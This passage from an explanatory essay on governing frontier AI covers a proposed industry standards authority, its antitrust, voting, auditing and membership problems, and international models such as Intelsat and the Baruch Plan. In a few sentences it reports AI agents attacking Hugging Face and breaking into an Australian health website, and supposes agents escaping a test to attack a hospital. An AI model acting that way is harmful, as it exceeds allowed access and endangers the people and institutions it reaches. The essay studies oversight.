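Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from the government to cover certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, since the three companies were already talking, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They may have had different conversations in mind, since discussing how to test a model is much safer legally than agreeing when to release it.

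Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Some members of Congress have also questioned the request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Even officials who favour cooperation think the law already permits it. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

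Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains the limits of the existing guidance. In a 2014 statement, the two federal competition agencies said that companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks, but the statement was not written for agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can also describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. A favourable answer would not stop private parties from suing, however, and those who win an antitrust case can collect three times their damages. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing principles were sufficient.

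Another law limits the damages that standards-writing organisations may have to pay, provided that their procedures are open and balance the interests involved, but it does not cover the companies that take part. FINRA is in a much stronger position. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Federal supervision would therefore both strengthen and protect an AI standards body, and the founders lost both advantages when the executive order stalled.

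### Who counts, and who sits on the board

So far, the planned authority has three units, all of them companies. Google is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a stake in the success of a competitor it would help regulate. Nobody has announced whether later members would have the same rights as the founders, or whether larger companies would have more votes.

The companies with the least representation are those that the standards cover but that have no vote. According to 李, Meta and many makers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations. The authority would decide which models are powerful enough to need evaluating, so its standards could later apply to those companies too. It has no evident way to make them comply, but if governments or large customers started to require its approval, Meta could have to follow rules written by three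 competitors.

The working group has discussed several possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. Some of these people had not been approached when The Information published its report. A respected chief executive could resist pressure from the founders for a while, but that would be hard to sustain if the founders appointed the board and funded the organization.

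The composition of that board is unknown. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes an operating board drawn from its member companies, and a similar board would exclude everyone else whom AI affects. FINRA reserves more seats for public governors than for industry ones, and small, medium-sized and large firms elect separate governors. An AI body could copy both rules, but it would still have to decide who represents the public, since software users, workers who may lose their jobs and hospitals exposed to cyberattacks want different things.

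### What it would decide, and how

The reported tasks are mostly technical. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and security failures, specify how companies should keep their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would share that work with CAISI. The reported tasks do not include slowing development, which Hassabis had proposed in July.

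No published account gives a voting rule for the authority. For some of its decisions, almost any rule would work. If the three founders want incident reports within 3, 7 and 15 days, for example, they can adopt the median, 7, which gives none of them a reason to exaggerate their preference. The pace of development is harder to agree on, and the nine developers in three blocs ended in a majority cycle over it.

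Decisions about a particular model raise a different problem, which is conflict of interest. Suppose the three founders vote on whether to delay OpenAI's next release. If OpenAI votes, it needs only one ally to block the delay, and Google or Anthropic may agree because they may want the same favour next month. If OpenAI abstains, the decision falls to its two main competitors, who would both gain from the delay. Requiring unanimity would give OpenAI a veto. The authority could avoid these conflicts by leaving such decisions to people who don't work for any developer, but the founders would then have to transfer real power to them.

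These outsiders would also need to decide in advance whether to vote on the delay itself or on the reasons for it. The two methods can give opposite results, as they did for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

Open membership can let companies recruit enough new members to swing a vote. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipe recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's rules permitted this, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the conduct was not exempt from antitrust law. An AI authority that lets companies bring in affiliates, investors or customers as voting members could have the same problem.

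### Finding out what members are doing

Testing a model just before its release can come too late, because the model may be most dangerous while its developer is still using it internally. About 1,200 agents took part in the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and roughly 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI was using only inside the company, so a pre-release test would not have caught it.

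FINRA's oversight has had a gap of this kind. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for years while he ran an enormous fraud, which collapsed in 2008. He conducted the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to examine.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would have permanent access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much as its employees do. They could observe a model before anyone decides to release it, but the company could still limit or end their access. The Standards Authority would accredit auditors, but the reported plan doesn't settle who would choose and pay them.

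Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which could matter more than the accreditation. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported that a factory met the legal limit when it did not. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and sometimes checked by a second measurement. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and those factories polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model, but the auditors in Gujarat made false reports because their income depended on the client.

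Companies also have to report their own accidents, and one that reports every failure can look less safe than one that reports none. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, and the government judged the company's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the government responded on 10 November by announcing plans to legislate for compulsory reporting with significant penalties. The announcement did not settle whether the government could use a company's report against that company. Without some protection, a developer may prefer to risk the penalty for not reporting, especially if outsiders are unlikely to discover the accident.

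### Leaving the authority, or never joining it

If a new model would earn its developer an extra $10 million a day, waiting 30 days for tests would cost $300 million. A member that can resign at any time will weigh that sum against the benefits of membership, such as customer trust or cheaper insurance. A broker that leaves FINRA has to give up the business, but no penalty for leaving the Standards Authority has been published. Members would be most tempted to leave when the authority wanted to delay a valuable model.

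The authority would also depend heavily on each founder. If it cost $300 million a year, split equally, each of the three would pay $100 million. If one left, the others would have to pay $150 million each or cut the budget by a third. In the model of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the centre of a small group stays honest because it loses a lot when any member leaves. The same pressure could keep the AI authority from ever ruling against a founder. FINRA has over 3,000 member firms, so it can do without almost any one of them. Fixing the levy several years in advance would make the AI authority less vulnerable, provided that a company still had to pay after leaving.

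The founders could try to make membership more valuable by refusing to deal with outsiders, as the brokers did with their discounts. Google could, for instance, refuse to rent computing power to developers that hadn't joined. An act of Congress allowed the brokers to discriminate. Without a similar act, a joint refusal by three of the largest AI companies would invite an antitrust suit and seem to prove Gomez right.

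Developers have so far joined different arrangements. In November, a group of companies and six governments, including Canada's and France's, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. Nobody has explained how these promises will be enforced.

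| Company | Founder of the planned authority | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes |

Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez objects more to who writes the rules than to having rules. Meta has joined only the accord, which leaves each company in charge of itself. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the powerful Kimi K3 model, appears in none of the three columns, and it's hard to see why it would submit to a body run by its American competitors. If it publishes a model for anyone to download, no standards body can recall the copies.

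A law can bind some companies that a private body can't. Australia's planned rules would apply to every developer of frontier AI that wants to operate there, whether or not it belongs to an industry body. A regulator enforcing such rules could adopt the Standards Authority's tests and give them legal force, which would save it the work of designing its own. The three founders would then be writing part of Australian law, and the Australian government would have good reason to ask for a seat on their board.

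## One international body or several

Australia's planned rules would bind any developer that wants to operate there, but no higher law can compel Australia, or any other state, to join an international authority. A state that joins can usually withdraw, and a powerful one can often ignore the authority's decisions without withdrawing. An international body for AI therefore has to make membership better for each state than staying out.

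### Centralising the rules

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other treaties to ask how far a single global institution should oversee AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, governments have put most trade rules under the World Trade Organization but spread environmental rules over hundreds of agreements.

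One argument for a single body is that it would have more political power. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and no environmental body had the authority to resolve the conflict. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so much stronger than environmental bodies that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade penalties for fear of breaking its rules. But even the WTO depends on its largest members. In December 2019 its appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments while remaining a member.

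A single body is also easier to take part in. Each environmental agreement has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, which is a heavy burden for small governments and campaign groups. Separate AI bodies would have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

However, large institutions take a long time to create. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. It also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments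 do. Meanwhile, whoever leads in AI can establish practices that later rules will have to accommodate.

A central body can be brittle once it is established. It gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. It may also be slow to adapt, as the International Labour Organization was when it struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. With several bodies, all would have to fail at once for governance to collapse. But as with the ten wells and the ten virus laboratories, this is reassuring only if any one of them could do the job alone.

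Strict rules also discourage states from joining. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could accept it without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. How far to relax the rules depends on which states are reluctant. Suppose five states would accept rules no stricter than 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2 respectively, and a treaty's effect is its strictness multiplied by its members' share of the world's advanced AI development.

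| Strictness | Members | Effect if each state has 20% of development | Effect if the two most reluctant have 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

When states have equal shares of development, a fairly strict treaty among three states achieves the most. When the reluctant states do most of the development, a weak treaty that includes them works better. AI is closer to the second case, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers. Cihon and colleagues discuss having a separate treaty for each subject, so that a major power could accept some rules without accepting them all.

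Having several bodies also lets states take a question to whichever suits them. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to a specialised agency, and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. Weaker parties can do this too. When official talks on landmines made little progress, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a separate ban, which states signed in Ottawa in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave.

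Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but a bad one could be worse because it would block better alternatives. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other or leave gaps. This is reasonable but gives little help to a government that has to choose now. Their cases show that each consideration matters, but not how much. They also concede that the WTO's strength may simply have reflected American support.

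### One project to build advanced AI

Some researchers want states to build advanced AI together as well as regulate it. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work that people do.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, member states would ban training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply to American developers. Members would make cloud companies block larger runs, check on each other, and deny advanced chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. All members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, but only selected scientists would see the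 most sensitive research.

The reason for a monopoly is that a model may become dangerous during training, before auditors see the finished product. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating research could slow it down, and that the limit on computing power would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less. They don't set out how member states would vote, and they leave aside political feasibility, which is the hardest part because the more faithfully members held back, the more an outsider could gain by building AGI first.

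Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs three effects of a smaller merger, of the Western projects only. Western companies would no longer race each other, but China might respond by speeding up. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more serious attempts at theft. Power would become more concentrated, because no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose abuses, and because the project would be closely tied to the American government.

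Forethought's best guess is that the merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. It assumes that governments could regulate the race between several Western companies fairly well. That assumption looks less safe in December 2026, when Congress has still passed no mandatory rules for them. Forethought also suggests a middle option, in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Like a federal design, this would centralise only the decision with the largest spillovers.

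### Why states joined Intelsat

Governments have built an important technology together before. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members would reduce this share, but the agreement guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, which left about 31.4 per cent for the Europeans.

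| Decision | Votes needed | Could the Europeans block it by voting together? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A majority | No |
| Fourteen important kinds | The United States plus 12.5% | Yes |
| Some of these, including budgets and launches, after 60 days | The United States plus 8.5% | No |

No decision could pass without the United States. On important matters, the United States needed some European support at first, but after 60 days it could settle questions such as the budget with support from only Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

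The United States could have built the satellites alone. It wanted partners because it hoped to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and bring poorer countries under its influence, which would have been harder with a system it had imposed. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, and it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Joining gave them access to American inventions, a return on their investment and a promise to renegotiate the terms. The renegotiated agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

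Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on this history and, unlike the 2024 note, tentatively favours an international project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If votes matched the planned investments, the nine founders would together have 67 per cent, so the United States would need the support of nearly all the other founders, or of some later members, to reach two thirds of the votes.

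These rules would have little effect if the United States could seize the finished system. The draft therefore gives every founder's leaders a switch that can shut down the project's data centres, and splits the encrypted model among the founders so that two thirds of them must agree to unlock it. This is a serious attempt to make the transfer of power hard to reverse. But half the computing power would be in the United States, and the switches would have to keep working even when the American government no longer wanted them to.

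Intelsat is better evidence that allies can share a profitable technology than that rivals can give up a dangerous one. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing system in 1971, which did Intelsat's members little harm, but a competing AGI project could harm everyone. The Europeans could also expect their bargaining position to improve as they caught up, whereas AGI might widen the leader's advantage and make a promise to renegotiate worth much less.

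Forethought would invite China to join as an ordinary member. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits even if they stayed out, and those that kept training them would lose all trade related to AI. To keep that trade, China would have to stop its own frontier development and rely on a project in which its main rival held most of the votes.

*Preamble for LessWrong* proposes leaving AGI to companies owned by shareholders around the world, with safeguards against expropriation. This needs less agreement between governments, but a foreign shareholder would probably have less say than a founding state would have in Forethought's plan.

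### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy. The authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working.

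The idea of common ownership came from an American government report, written by a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal and published that March. The group thought that inspection alone would fail, because the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues make much the same case for a monopoly on advanced AI, but they cite as precedents the Montreal Protocol, a trade agreement that helped poorer countries get medicines, and the secrecy of the wartime Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project is a poor choice, since Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the bomb.

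Baruch added automatic penalties and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He refused to give up the veto. The Soviet government also objected that foreign ownership and inspection would interfere in its internal affairs. It later accepted periodic inspections, but never common ownership.

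On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan still needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which had the most reason to refuse it. The talks were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own bomb program while the United States kept a stockpile. Gromyko's proposal required the United States to destroy its stockpile before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Giving up the veto would also have exposed the Soviet Union to penalties chosen by a majority friendly to Washington. But a different voting rule might not have saved Baruch's plan, since Stalin was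 already determined to have a bomb.

China would have similar reasons to refuse a project in which the United States held 52 per cent of the votes. Giving China a veto would answer that objection but would also let it block action against itself. Verification might be easier in one respect, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. But a state can copy a trained model in secret, which it can't do with uranium.

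### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders who endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, and listed the United States, China, Britain and France as absent. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

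The call is not binding and creates no institution, and the body it describes would have no stated power to stop a developer. Støre compared that body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency inspects nuclear sites under agreements with each state and can refer violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty that required it to accept inspections, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

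Without the United States and China, the signatories have authority over few of the leading developers. But they have some leverage because the Netherlands is among them, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing the most advanced chips.

The United States and China have been holding their own talks. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and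 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working (*Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Rediff also quotes the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi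 Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

The dialogue is a meeting with no authority over either government, since neither has agreed to defer to its decisions. Still, if an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick call through this channel might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. The channel works only if a government reports its own accidents honestly and the other believes it.

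Britain wants an agreement among the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes leaders will approve a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists its proposed safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and benefits for the public. The National reports that the government has spoken of a regulatory coalition of the willing, which suggests Britain might go ahead without every member.

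Burnham's model for the compact is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to apply itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Such principles can matter without being law. Most G20 members have written international bank capital standards, which are not legally binding, into national rules, though often late and with exceptions. If governments treated the compact the same way, it would have some coordinating authority, at least over the rules it covered.

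The G20's record on AI gives less reason for confidence. The principles its members adopted in 2019 were non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, found no language of rivalry over AI in 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, but diplomats choose such wording carefully, so it is weak evidence of what their governments will do. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States stayed away from the 2025 summit and refused to join its declaration. Burnham acknowledges that safety measures can't wait for the Manchester summit (Mediafax, *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and governments could start using them without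 waiting for a compact.
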